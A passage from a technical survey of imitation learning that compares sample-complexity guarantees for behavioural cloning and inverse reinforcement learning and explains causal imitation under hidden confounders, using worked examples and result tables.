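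If the class contains the expert's reward and nothing in the environment is random, then $d_*=\lambda d$ and the divergence falls as $d/n$. Random transitions can make $d_*$ larger. In the gambling example, if the expert's true probability of gambling is 60%, the variance of the prize count is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ and the Hessian is $0.6\times0.4/4=0.06$. So $d_*$ is 3.5 instead of 1, and the game needs 3.5 times as many demonstrations as maximum likelihood for the same accuracy.

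The error also has a lower bound, even if the observer already knows the weights to within an arbitrarily narrow range. For large enough $n$, any estimator's squared error in the same norm is at least a constant times $\lambda d/n$, with probability at least one half, for some true weights in that range. This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the class is right and transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to reach the lower rate, but its loss is generally not convex in that case, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can reach that rate with a manageable amount of computation.

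The fast rate applies to the distribution of trajectories. The resulting limit on the gap in return between expert and imitator shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, as expected when the expert randomises. For example, with ten features, 1,000 demonstrations and deterministic transitions, the expected divergence is about $d/(2n)=0.005$. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of that size limits the gap to $0.05R$ for any reward whose total lies between 0 and $R$.

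### Reward class or policy class

Cloning also reaches the rate $d/n$ if the logarithm of the expert's policy is linear in $d$ known features, up to normalisation. So, ignoring computation, the better method is the one whose class describes the expert with fewer parameters.

A taxi driver's turn at each junction depends on the destination and the whole road network, but three weights on time, distance and tolls might explain all of the turns. A policy class could need thousands of parameters to represent the same behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning should need fewer demonstrations than cloning. Cloning should need fewer for a night watchman who turns left at every corridor, because his rule is very short and there may be no weighting of time and distance that makes his round soft-optimal.

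The reward class has another advantage if it contains the reward the observer will use to judge the imitator. The game then limits the gap directly, through the features, so the imitator doesn't have to reproduce the expert's whole distribution of trajectories.

### When the class leaves out the expert

A small language model trained to imitate a large one may be unable to represent it. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study misspecification, where the policy class does not contain the expert. Suppose the best policy in the class is within squared Hellinger distance $\epsilon^2$ of the expert. They prove that minimizing the logarithmic loss can select a policy whose squared distance from the expert is of order $\min(1,\epsilon^2T)$, even if no policy in the class gives any action a very small probability.

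For example, suppose a writer answers each prompt with 1,000 symbols, each heads or tails. On 99% of prompts the writer flips a fair coin for each symbol, and on the other 1% writes only heads. The class has two models. Model A flips a fair coin on every prompt. Model B writes only heads on the rare prompts, but on the common ones it flips a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. The last column gives the chance of producing at most 525 heads.

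| | Expected log-loss per symbol, above the writer's own | Squared Hellinger distance (at most 2) | At most 525 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| Model A | 0.0069 | 0.02 | 95% |
| Model B | 0.0050 | 1.4 | 6% |

With enough data, minimizing the logarithmic loss selects model B. Model A can go wrong on only 1% of prompts, but every symbol it writes on those prompts adds to its loss. Model B's loss per symbol is slightly lower, but its small bias spoils nearly every long sequence.

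The guarantee of Foster and colleagues still holds if they measure misspecification by the chi-squared divergence, but this divergence is enormous for model A because it gives the all-heads sequence a probability of $2^{-1000}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also allow misspecification, but their bound compares KL divergences, which add up over steps. In this example the KL divergence is 6.9 for model A and 5.0 for model B, so model B also scores better on their measure, although it is the worse model.

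The demonstrations contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method called the $\rho$-estimator gets within a constant factor of the best squared distance, whatever the horizon. However, the estimator requires solving a min-max problem that is impractical for large models. They also prove that any method, offline or online, that minimises a sum of per-step losses can be worse than the best policy by a factor of order $T$.

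Computation limits what other methods can achieve. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor far below a power of $T$ for models that choose each token with log-linear probabilities. If there are only two tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce it to about $T/K$ for any constant $K$.

### Continuous actions

A robot's actions are often real numbers, such as the torque on a joint. The measure used so far counts an imitator as disagreeing with the expert even if it applies 0.3128 where the expert applies 0.3127. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner given $n$ exact samples of a function can approximate it to within about $1/n$ and still get its exact value wrong almost everywhere. The probability of disagreeing at least once is then 1, and bounds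 based on that probability guarantee nothing. A useful bound has to account for the size of the errors, including how small errors can grow.

Their construction uses a state $x$ with two coordinates. The next state is $A_ix$ plus the action, where the imitator doesn't know whether $i$ is 1 or 2, and the expert's action is $K_ix$. For one choice of their parameter, the matrices are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.75\\-0.75&0\end{pmatrix},\quad K_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1.5&-0.75\\0.75&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.875&0.75\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.875&-0.75\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

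Both systems are stable, meaning that disturbances die out if nobody acts. Each expert brings its system to zero in one step. The demonstrations start with the first coordinate at zero, so only the second columns of the matrices affect them. These columns are the same in both systems, so the demonstrations don't show which system produced them.

An imitator that copies the expert there must still choose how strongly to respond to the first coordinate. If it responds with gain $k$, each step multiplies an error in that coordinate by $1.5+k$ in one system and by $-0.875+k$ in the other. These multipliers differ by 2.375, so for every $k$ at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. In that system the error grows by at least 18.75% a step, or almost a thousandfold in 40 steps. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but wouldn't imitate the expert.

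To ensure that there is an error to grow, half of the episodes start in another region, where the expert follows a curved function. The imitator can learn this function only to within some $\epsilon_n$, and its mistake shifts the first coordinate. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, although the error in the expert's states can be as small as order $\epsilon_n$, the gap in the worst case is at least a constant times

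$$\min\{1.05^{\,T}\epsilon_n,\;c\},$$

where $c$ depends on how smooth the imitator's policy is. If $\epsilon_n=1/n$, adding 100 steps multiplies the demonstrations needed by about 130, until the gap reaches the ceiling $c$. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy, either deterministic or with the same random noise in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning without a simulator is therefore no exception, and knowing the reward doesn't help. If the system may be unstable when nobody acts, and has enough dimensions, the gap can grow as $2^T\epsilon_n$ whatever kind of policy the algorithm returns.

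An imitator that knows the dynamics can avoid the problem by considering only policies that stabilise the system. Varied demonstrations also help. If the expert's states are spread smoothly over a region and the expert corrects disturbances, plain cloning's gap grows only linearly with $T$.

More complicated policies can also help. In experiments on the construction, ordinary cloning did worse in execution as training went on, and eventually did worse than random actions, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Policies that committed to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth, because the system is stable while a fixed sequence of actions runs. Continuous actions do not always lead to exponential growth, since the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had them and longer episodes did not hurt its performance.

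### The guarantees side by side

The table leaves out constants and logarithms of $n$ and $1/\delta$. Reward matching is the method from the previous section that compares total rewards along the two sets of trajectories.

| Method | Access beyond demonstrations | Class assumed | Bound on the imitation gap | Rewards for which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with error rate $\epsilon$ in the expert's states (Ross and Bagnell) | None | Any that achieves $\epsilon$ | $T^2\epsilon$ | Between 0 and 1 per step |
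| DAgger (Ross and colleagues) | Environment and expert's answers | One policy has error $\epsilon$ on all collected states | $uT\epsilon$ plus a constant | Between 0 and 1 per step, with a single mistake costing at most $u$ |
| Reward matching with error $\epsilon$ per step (Swamy and colleagues) | Simulator or environment | Reward class containing the true reward | $\epsilon T$ | Those in the class |
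| Cloning state by state (Rajaraman and colleagues) | None | Finite states, any rule at each step | $\lvert S\rvert T^2/n$ | Between 0 and 1 per step |
| MIMIC-MD (Rajaraman and colleagues) | Transition law | The same, with a deterministic expert | Smaller of $T\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/n}$ and $\lvert S\rvert T^{3/2}/n$ | Between 0 and 1 per step |
| Log-loss cloning, deterministic expert (Foster and colleagues) | None | Policy class $\Pi$ containing the expert's policy | $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | Total between 0 and $R$ |
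| Log-loss cloning, random expert (Foster and colleagues) | None | The same | $\sigma\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}+R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | Total between 0 and $R$ |
| Entropy-regularised game (*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) | Transition law, here deterministic | Soft-optimal expert, reward linear in $d$ features | $R\sqrt{d/n}$ | Total between 0 and $R$, inside the reward class or not |
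| Cloning with continuous actions (Simchowitz and colleagues) | None | Smooth policies, an expert who corrects disturbances, well-spread states | $T$ times the action error in the expert's states, plus a term for poor coverage | Bounded, and changing gradually with state and action |

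## When the expert sees what the imitator cannot

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the imitator sees everything the expert acts on. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin $U$ that only the expert sees. The expert chooses heads or tails, $X$, and earns 1 if its choice matches the coin and 0 otherwise. It always sets $X=U$, so it always earns 1. The log contains only the choices, half of them heads. An imitator that copies these frequencies perfectly earns 0.5 on average, however long the log is. No other rule does better, because the imitator's choice cannot depend on the coin.

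Hidden information isn't always this harmful. If the expert had used the coin only to choose between two equally good options, copying the frequencies would match its return exactly, and the log would look the same as it does in the harmful case. So the observer needs to know which variables affect which others to tell whether imitation can work.

### Causal diagrams and imitability

In a structural causal model, a function computes each variable from its direct causes and some random background factors. The causal diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a two-headed arrow between variables that share an unobserved cause. Replacing the expert with an imitator is an intervention that substitutes the imitator's policy $\pi$ for the function that produced the action $X$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The reward $Y$ then has the distribution $P(y\mid do(\pi))$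 instead of the expert's $P(y)$.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study a single decision whose reward is unobserved. They call the expert's performance imitable if the observer can use the distribution of the observed variables to compute a policy with $P(y\mid do(\pi))=P(y)$ in every model that fits the causal diagram. The policy may use only what the imitator sees. Such a policy matches the whole distribution of the reward, so its imitation gap is zero.

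The direct-parents theorem shows that an imitator can match the expert by copying the expert's action probabilities given the direct causes of the action, if the imitator observes all of those causes and no unobserved factor affects both the action and another variable. This is the causal justification for behavioural cloning.

When the imitator sees less than the expert, the expert's action may carry information about the reward that is hidden from the imitator. This information travels along paths in the diagram, following arrows in either direction. Conditioning on a variable blocks a path through it, unless the variable is a collider, which means that two arrows on the path point into it. A collider blocks the path by default, and conditioning on it or on one of its effects opens the path. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but anyone who knows whether they match can infer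 one from the other.

A set $Z$ of variables visible to the imitator satisfies the π-backdoor criterion if it blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$ after we delete the arrows leaving $X$. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if such a set exists, and that $\pi(x\mid z)=P(x\mid z)$ is then an imitating policy.

To see why this policy works, note that the criterion implies $P(y\mid do(x),z)=P(y\mid x,z)$. Among cases with the same $z$, choosing $x$ has the same consequences whoever chooses it. The imitator's reward distribution is therefore

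$$P(y\mid do(\pi))=\sum_z P(z)\sum_x P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid x,z)=P(y).$$

The reward is hidden, so the observer doesn't know $P(y\mid x,z)$, but they don't need it. The imitator only has to produce the same joint distribution of $x$ and $z$ as the expert.

### An observed variable that does harm

Zhang and colleagues' main example uses drone recordings of motorway traffic. The recordings show the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches. If the light affects the reward only through the driver's action, positions and speeds satisfy the criterion. If it also affects the reward directly, no observed variable can block the path from the action through the light to the reward. In one version of this case, the driver always gets a reward of 1 and a perfect clone gets 0.5.

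Now suppose the tail light affects the reward only through the driver's action, and the recordings also show whether a car alongside brakes. That car reacts to both the tail light and the weather, which also affects the reward. Its braking is therefore a collider, so conditioning the policy on it, though seemingly useful, opens a path from the action to the reward.

In a simplified version, the tail light is on half the time and the road is icy half the time, independently. The driver brakes exactly when the light is on. The car alongside brakes if the light is on or the road is icy. The reward is 1 for braking on a dry road or not braking on an icy one, and 0 otherwise. The driver earns 0.5 on average, and so does an imitator that ignores the other car and brakes half the time.

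An imitator that takes the other car into account earns only 1/3 on average, even with a perfect fit to unlimited data. When the other car doesn't brake, the road is dry and the light is off, so neither driver nor imitator brakes and both earn 0. When it does brake, the driver brakes two-thirds of the time and earns 2/3 on average, because whenever the light is off in these cases, the road must be icy. The imitator also brakes two-thirds of the time but can't tell when the light is off, so it earns 4/9. The other car brakes three-quarters of the time, so the imitator's overall average is 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3.

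Zhang and colleagues tested their own version in simulation. When the imitator used only the speed of the car in front, its reward distribution differed from the expert's by 0.0018, measured as the sum of absolute differences. The difference rose to 0.2937 when the imitator also used the braking of the car alongside.

### Matching a return that cannot be computed

In causal inference, a policy's return is identifiable if every model that fits the data and the causal diagram gives it the same value. The return is never identifiable when the reward is unobserved, but Zhang and colleagues show that this does not settle whether an imitator can match the expert.

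If the action affects the reward only through an observed variable $W$, and no hidden factor interferes, an imitator that copies the expert's action frequencies earns exactly what the expert earns, even though nobody can compute what any policy earns.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose $W$ copies the action 90% of the time, and the reward, recorded this time, is 1 if $W$ matches a hidden coin. The expert copies the coin and earns 0.9. The observer can compute the effect of each action from the log with the front-door formula,

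$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_w P(w\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(y\mid x',w)\,P(x').$$

The answer is that either action earns 0.5. The observer knows what every policy would earn, and no policy matches the expert.

Sometimes the numbers in the log permit imitation even though the diagram alone doesn't guarantee it. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a hidden factor affects both the action and a recorded outcome, so the π-backdoor criterion fails. The expert gets the good outcome 82% of the time, and the front-door formula shows that always choosing action 0 does too. This also works for a hidden reward if the policy affects it only through some recorded variable $S$. The imitator then needs to match only the distribution of $S$. With two actions and two values of $S$, it should choose action 1 with probability

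$$\pi(1)=\frac{P(S=1)-P(S=1\mid do(0))}{P(S=1\mid do(1))-P(S=1\mid do(0))},$$

provided this lies between 0 and 1.

### Several actions in a row

When the expert makes several decisions, a later one can sometimes make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose a caretaker phones a courier each morning to say which of two doors will be unlocked. The courier writes the door on a slip, drives to the building and goes to the door written on it. An imitator that can't hear the call has to write down a door at random. If it then follows the slip, as the courier does, it goes to the wrong door half the time.

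But suppose the imitator can see on arrival which door is unlocked. In the log the courier always goes to the unlocked door, so an imitator that learns to predict the courier's choice from which door is unlocked always gets in. It uses information the courier never looked at, and its mistake on the slip no longer matters.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turn this idea into a criterion. Each action $X_i$ is given a set $Z_i$ of variables that the imitator will have seen by then. To check $X_i$, we first redraw the diagram so that every later action depends only on its own set. The action passes if $Z_i$ meets the backdoor condition in the new diagram, or if the action no longer affects the reward there. The slip passes in the second way. Kumor and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable if and only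 if some choice of sets lets every action pass, and they give an algorithm that finds such sets in polynomial time.

The redrawing distinguishes this criterion from the sequential backdoor criterion, which was already used to estimate the effects of a series of actions. The older criterion cuts later actions off from their causes, so it can fail to account for the imitator's later actions responding to hidden variables. Kumor and colleagues' counterexample has two hidden coins, each showing 0 or 1. The expert sets $X_1$ equal to the first coin. It then sees whether the coins differ, and sets $X_2$ to 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The reward is 1 if an even number of $X_1$, $X_2$ and the second coin equal 1. The expert always earns 1. The older criterion holds, but an imitator has to guess the first coin and can't average more than 0.5. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*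 gives examples in both directions, so neither criterion implies the other.

Kumor and colleagues also cloned experts in 10,000 random models for each of several diagrams. Where imitation was possible, the sets of variables chosen by their criterion left an average gap between imitator and expert of about 0.05 percentage points, roughly the sampling error. Using every observed variable raised the gap to as much as 0.26 points, and using only those the expert used raised it to as much as 0.27. These averages are small, but the gap can be far larger in particular models, as the courier example shows.

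### A compass in the wind

For an episode of 1,000 steps, the diagram has thousands of variables and the chosen sets grow with time. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, avoid this by assuming that influences, including hidden ones, reach back at most $k$ steps and that every step has the same causal structure. They prove that, under these assumptions, sets found in a diagram of $k+1$ steps can be used for the whole episode.

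They tested this on simulated robots that walk through mazes. In one task the expert sees which way an ant-like robot faces, but the imitator has only a compass. Wind disturbs the compass and also makes the goal harder to reach, so the compass is a collider, like the car alongside. A humanoid task has a similar misleading sensor. The table compares cloning with and without that sensor.

| Task | Expert's success | Cloning without the sensor | Cloning with the sensor |
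|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

In the bottom row the differences are within the margin of error. In the ant mazes they are large, but the test also changed the wind. When Tagor and colleagues trained three other imitation methods under the original wind, the versions with and without the sensor earned similar returns. A test under the original conditions would therefore not have revealed these large differences. Imitability concerns an unchanged environment, so the experiment tests a stronger requirement. The exact guarantee also does not cover the experiment, because the imitator cannot observe the robot's true orientation and the full criterion fails.

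### Hidden influences that operate only sometimes

An ordinary causal diagram shows that one variable can affect another, but not when. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, label the arrows with the circumstances in which an influence disappears. For instance, a speed limit affects a driver on an open road but not in heavy traffic. If the recordings omit the speed limit, an imitator can still match the driver in heavy traffic.

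Such labels can make the whole problem imitable. Suppose a hidden variable affects the expert's action only on weekdays and the reward only at weekends. The plain diagram contains both arrows and fails the π-backdoor criterion, but on any day one arrow is absent. An imitator can therefore match the expert by copying the expert's weekday action frequencies on weekdays and weekend action frequencies at weekends.

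Jamshidi and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable only if the diagram for each combination of circumstances passes the ordinary test. Under an added assumption about the diagram's structure, passing all these tests is also sufficient. Without labels, a single check of blocked paths is enough for one action, but adding labels makes the problem NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist.

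### Causal confusion

An imitator can also fail when it sees everything the expert acts on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. If the driver brakes for 20 consecutive steps out of every 1,000, this rule is wrong only on the step when braking starts and the step when it ends, an error rate of 0.2%. But an imitator that drives by this rule never starts braking, because the light comes on only after it brakes.

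Unlike in the coin example, the log contains the right answer, because the driver starts to brake for a pedestrian while the light is still off. But those moments are rare, so a policy can fit the log well without learning from them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, therefore regard de Haan and colleagues' examples as covariate shift, where the imitator reaches different situations from the expert, rather than unobserved confounding.

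Extra information can make this failure more likely. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues in which an imitator that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's held-out actions better than one that didn't. But it drove worse, scoring 145 on distance to the other's 269 and having 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in the video game Pong when they added the previous action to the screen.

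Their remedy trains one network to represent a separate policy for each of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ observed variables. To find the right subset, they either ask the expert what to do in states where the policies differ most, or run the policies and compare their returns. Running the policies requires a measured reward but no further questions to the expert. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where the misleading variable is the expert's previous action. Because that variable is known in advance, the paper's method can work from the log alone.

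### Hidden contexts that the history reveals

Past actions are also misleading when the expert knows something that the imitator could eventually work out. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study episodes with a hidden context $c$ that stays fixed throughout and affects the reward or the transitions. Only the expert sees $c$, but the imitator can infer it from the history of states and actions.

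In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of several levers is correct for the whole episode. Suppose there are five levers, and the expert pulls the correct one 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but it is wrong 20% of the time. The log contains the pulls and the signals, but not the reward.

The imitator's first pull is a guess. Suppose the signal then indicates that the lever was wrong. This signal is four times as likely if the lever is wrong as if it is correct, so the imitator should divide the odds of that lever against any other by 4. But a cloned policy has learned from histories in which the expert chose the levers, and the expert is 36 times as likely to pull the correct lever as any particular wrong one. The clone treats its own guess as equally strong evidence, so it multiplies the odds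 by $36/4=9$ and becomes more confident in the lever despite the negative signal. Swamy and colleagues call the resulting repetition of past actions latching.

In general, the two ways of inferring the context from a history $h_t$ are

$$p_{\text{clone}}(c\mid h_t)\propto p(c)\prod_{i<t}\pi^E(a_i\mid s_i,c)\,P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c),$$

$$p_{\text{interactive}}(c\mid h_t)\propto p(c)\prod_{i<t}P(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,c).$$

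The interactive version leaves out the expert's action probabilities because the imitator chose the actions itself. It can learn about the context only from their consequences.

In experiments with five levers and 2,000 pulls, the interactive learner matched the expert at every setting where the signal was informative. The learner that used the cloning formula succeeded at some settings but latched at others, where it was right in only one episode out of five. A small change in either error rate could turn success into failure.

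Interactive training means training on the imitator's own trajectories, either with answers from the expert or by matching rewards in the environment. Swamy and colleagues prove that it recovers the expert's average performance under a condition they call asymptotic realizability. This condition requires that, as the episode goes on, the history comes to contain enough information to reproduce the relevant rewards or action values, and that some available policy has a matching error that shrinks to zero. If the imitator then solves the game from "Imitation as a game against an unknown reward" to within $\epsilon$, its long-run gap per step is at most $\epsilon$ when it matches rewards and at most $H\epsilon$ when it queries the expert, where $H$ is again the loss from one mistake if the expert takes over afterwards.

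The corresponding bound for cloning adds up the errors from all steps, including early ones made before the imitator could know the context. Swamy and colleagues show that in some problems this bound can't be improved. The cloned policy's error in the expert's states may vanish over time while its early mistakes keep reducing its reward.

This guarantee is consistent with the stricter results of Kumor and colleagues, who require the imitator to match the expert from the start in every model that fits the diagram. Here early losses don't count, because they disappear from a long-run average. The condition rules out fresh coin tosses at each step that leave no trace, and early guesses from which the imitator can't recover, such as one that sends it over a cliff.

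Swamy and colleagues also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert knew. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average. Policies trained interactively with DAgger did not decline sharply, and with enough time the history helped them predict the expert's actions.

### Noise in both states and actions

So far the hidden variable has been something the expert knows. Wind that neither the expert nor the imitator observes can also distort the log, as Swamy and colleagues show in their paper on correlated noise. Suppose a pilot tries to keep a drone on a straight line. Let $s_t$ be its distance from the line, and let each action change that distance, so $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$. The pilot intends to correct half the error at each step, but gusts affect the recorded action:

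$$a_t=-0.5\,s_t+u_t+u_{t-1}.$$

The gusts $u_t$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Each lasts two steps, so $u_{t-1}$ affects both $s_t$, through the previous action, and $a_t$. When the drone is to the left, the wind is often still pushing it left, which makes the pilot's corrections look weaker than they are. In a long log, the best linear prediction of the action is $-0.25\,s_t$, so a clone corrects only a quarter of the error. In the same wind, its average squared distance from the line is 8, compared with 4 for the pilot.

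Economists handle this problem with an instrumental variable, a source of variation that is unrelated to the noise. It must be independent of the noise, be correlated with the input, and affect the output only through the input. Here the previous state $s_{t-1}$ qualifies. It came before the gust $u_{t-1}$, helps determine $s_t$, and affects the pilot's next action only through $s_t$. The pilot's true response is then

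$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t-1},a_t)}{\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t-1},s_t)}=\frac{-1.5}{3}=-0.5.$$

For nonlinear policies, Swamy and colleagues look for a policy whose average prediction, given each past state, equals the average recorded action. One of their algorithms generates new samples of the current state from past states, using a simulator if one is available, and fits the policy to those samples. The other solves a two-player game and needs only the log. Both compared favourably with behavioural cloning on simulated control tasks.

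The method works even when the backdoor criteria fail, because it assumes that noise is added to the intended action. If wind changed the pilot's response in a more complicated way, the observer could generally use the past state only to bound that response. If gusts last longer, the instrument must be an earlier state, which is less informative about the current one.

### Hidden knowledge and hidden noise together

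An expert's log can contain both problems. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, give the example of airline tickets. The staff who set profit margins know about seasonal demand and special events, which the log omits. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know when they decide, also affect the final price. Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

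$$a_t=\pi^E(s_t,u^o_t)+u^\varepsilon_t,$$

where the expert sees $u^o_t$, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise with mean zero that nobody sees.

An imitator without $u^o_t$ can't reproduce the expert's policy, so it aims for the best prediction of the expert's intended action from the history, $\pi_h(h_t)=\mathbb E[\pi^E(s_t,u^o_t)\mid h_t]$. Predicting the recorded action $a_t$ from the history would give a different answer, because recent history also contains information about the noise. Shao and colleagues therefore assume that noise $k$ or more steps apart is independent. Given only the history up to step $t-k$, the noise at step $t$ averages to zero, which leaves the moment condition

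$$\mathbb E\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0.$$

The DML-IL algorithm uses the older history $h_{t-k}$ as an instrumental variable. It learns to generate the next $k$ steps from $h_{t-k}$, then fits a policy to the generated histories and actions.

They bound the imitation gap over $T$ steps by

$$T^2\big(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu+2\delta\big).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error in the moment condition, and $\nu$ measures how large the policy's error can be when the error in that condition is small. $\nu$ grows with $k$ as the instrument weakens. The constant $c$ measures how much a shift in the action changes the distribution of the noisy result, and $\delta$ measures how much of the expert's knowledge cannot be determined from the history.

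More data can reduce $\varepsilon$ but not $\delta$. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has 500 steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible gap once $\delta$ is above 0.001. Another problem is that $\nu$ is defined by comparing policies with the expert's own, so it is infinite whenever $\pi_h$ is an available policy and the history leaves some of the expert's intended action uncertain. The bound is then informative only if we measure $\nu$ against $\pi_h$ instead. Since DML-IL learns from the expert's histories, its policy can also still treat its own past actions as the expert's, as the clone with the levers did.

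Shao and colleagues tested DML-IL on a simulated ticket market and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. The robots had to run at a changing target speed that only the expert saw. On all four tasks, DML-IL earned the highest average reward of the imitation methods, including the game-based method of Swamy and colleagues, which removes the noise but ignores the expert's extra knowledge. In the ticket market, cloning earned little more than random actions, with or without the history, so the history didn't help unless the method also handled the noise. DML-IL's advantage in the ticket market shrank as the noise lasted longer, and when it lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did about as well as the method that ignores the expert's knowledge.

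DML-IL requires the observer to know $k$ or an upper bound on it. The data generally can't confirm either, although independence tests can give indirect evidence. The noise must also be additive. Shao and colleagues consider this reasonable for drones and ticket prices, but warn that it often fails in health care, where hidden factors typically act nonlinearly.

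## Using causal diagrams inside the reward game

An imitator that copies the expert's choices can match the expert but not reliably beat it. In the game against an unknown reward, an imitator can beat a mediocre expert if the observer knows something about the reward, such as that collisions are bad. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows when an imitator can still do this if the expert acts on information missing from the log.

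The ordinary game can fail there because hidden information distorts the apparent reward. In one of their examples, a driver hears a car horn that aerial recordings miss, always reacts correctly and always earns 1. The average reward in the log is therefore 1 for every action in every recorded situation. If the game treats these averages as what anyone would earn, every policy appears to earn 1. But an imitator that can't hear the horn earns 0.5 whatever it does.

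### From the diagram to the game

The first step is to choose a policy scope, which lists the recorded variables that the rule for each action may use. The scope must satisfy the sequential π-backdoor criterion from the previous section and be minimal, meaning that removing any variable would violate the criterion.

Extra variables can harm an imitator that optimises even when they don't harm one that copies. Suppose there are three hidden coins, A, B and C, each showing 0 or 1. Sensor 1 shows whether A and C differ, and sensor 2 shows whether A and B differ. The expert picks its first action at random, sets its second equal to B, and earns 1 if the first action differs from C. The diagram allows both actions to affect the reward. If the first action may use sensor 1 and the second may use sensor 2, the scope passes the criterion, and an imitator that copies the expert earns 0.5 on average,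 the same as the expert.

But in the log, the two sensors and the second action together reveal C. An optimiser that uses this pattern would set the first action equal to the first sensor and the second action to the opposite of the second sensor. Its predicted reward would be 1 every time, but it would still earn 0.5, because its own second action carries no information about B. A minimal scope leaves out the first sensor, which removes the false pattern.

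The second step is to rewrite both returns. Let $x$ stand for the actions that affect the reward, $z$ for the variables their rules use, and $r(x,z)$ for the expert's average reward given both. The expert's return is $\sum_{x,z}P(x,z)\,r(x,z)$. Ruan and colleagues prove that, with a minimal scope, the imitator's return is

$$\sum_{x,z}\rho_\pi(x,z)\,r(x,z),\qquad \rho_\pi(x,z)=\prod_i P(z_i\mid x_{<i},z_{<i})\,\pi_i(x_i\mid z_i),$$

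where $x_{<i}$ and $z_{<i}$ are the earlier actions and variables. The same unknown function $r$ appears in both returns, and the observer can estimate everything else from the log. This requires no simulator, but the log must contain the actions the imitator is considering.

The third step is to play the game over the reward class $\mathcal R$:

$$\nu=\min_\pi\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{x,z}r(x,z)\,\big[P(x,z)-\rho_\pi(x,z)\big].$$

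Kumor and colleagues proved that copying the expert's frequencies within the scope gives a gap of zero under every reward compatible with the diagram. Therefore, $\nu$ is at most zero.

Both earlier algorithms then need only small changes. The multiplicative-weights version uses features of $x$ and $z$ and finds the best policy within the scope in each round. In the adversarial version, the classifier takes only the variables in $x$ and $z$ as input.

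### Matching and exceeding need different assumptions

This example retells one of the paper's simulations as a story about a garden. A gardener has half of all mornings off and waters the garden on those mornings. The gardener also weeds on 75% of mornings, chosen at random. It rains on half of all nights, independently. The soil is wet if it rained or the gardener watered, so it is wet on 75% of mornings. The log omits the rain and the gardener's mornings off, but it records whether a neighbour went mushroom picking, which happens if it rained and the gardener has the morning off.

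The neighbour is a collider, and the minimal scope uses no variables. The table gives average rewards for two possible goals. The gardener may value weeding and wet soil equally, or may grow cacti and lose 1 unit of reward whenever the soil is wet.

| Who acts | Weeding and wet soil worth 0.5 each | Wet soil costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The gardener | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Imitator that copies, ignoring the neighbour | 0.75 | −0.75 |
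| Imitator that copies, using the neighbour | 0.71 | −0.67 |
| Game in which either feature may be good or bad | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Game in which both features are good | 1 | −1 |
| Game in which only wet soil counts, and is good | 0.5 to 1 | −1 |

An imitator that copies the gardener but ignores the neighbour matches the gardener under both goals. This guarantee follows from the diagram and holds even if the reward is unknown. An imitator that takes the neighbour into account loses the guarantee, even if it fits the log perfectly.

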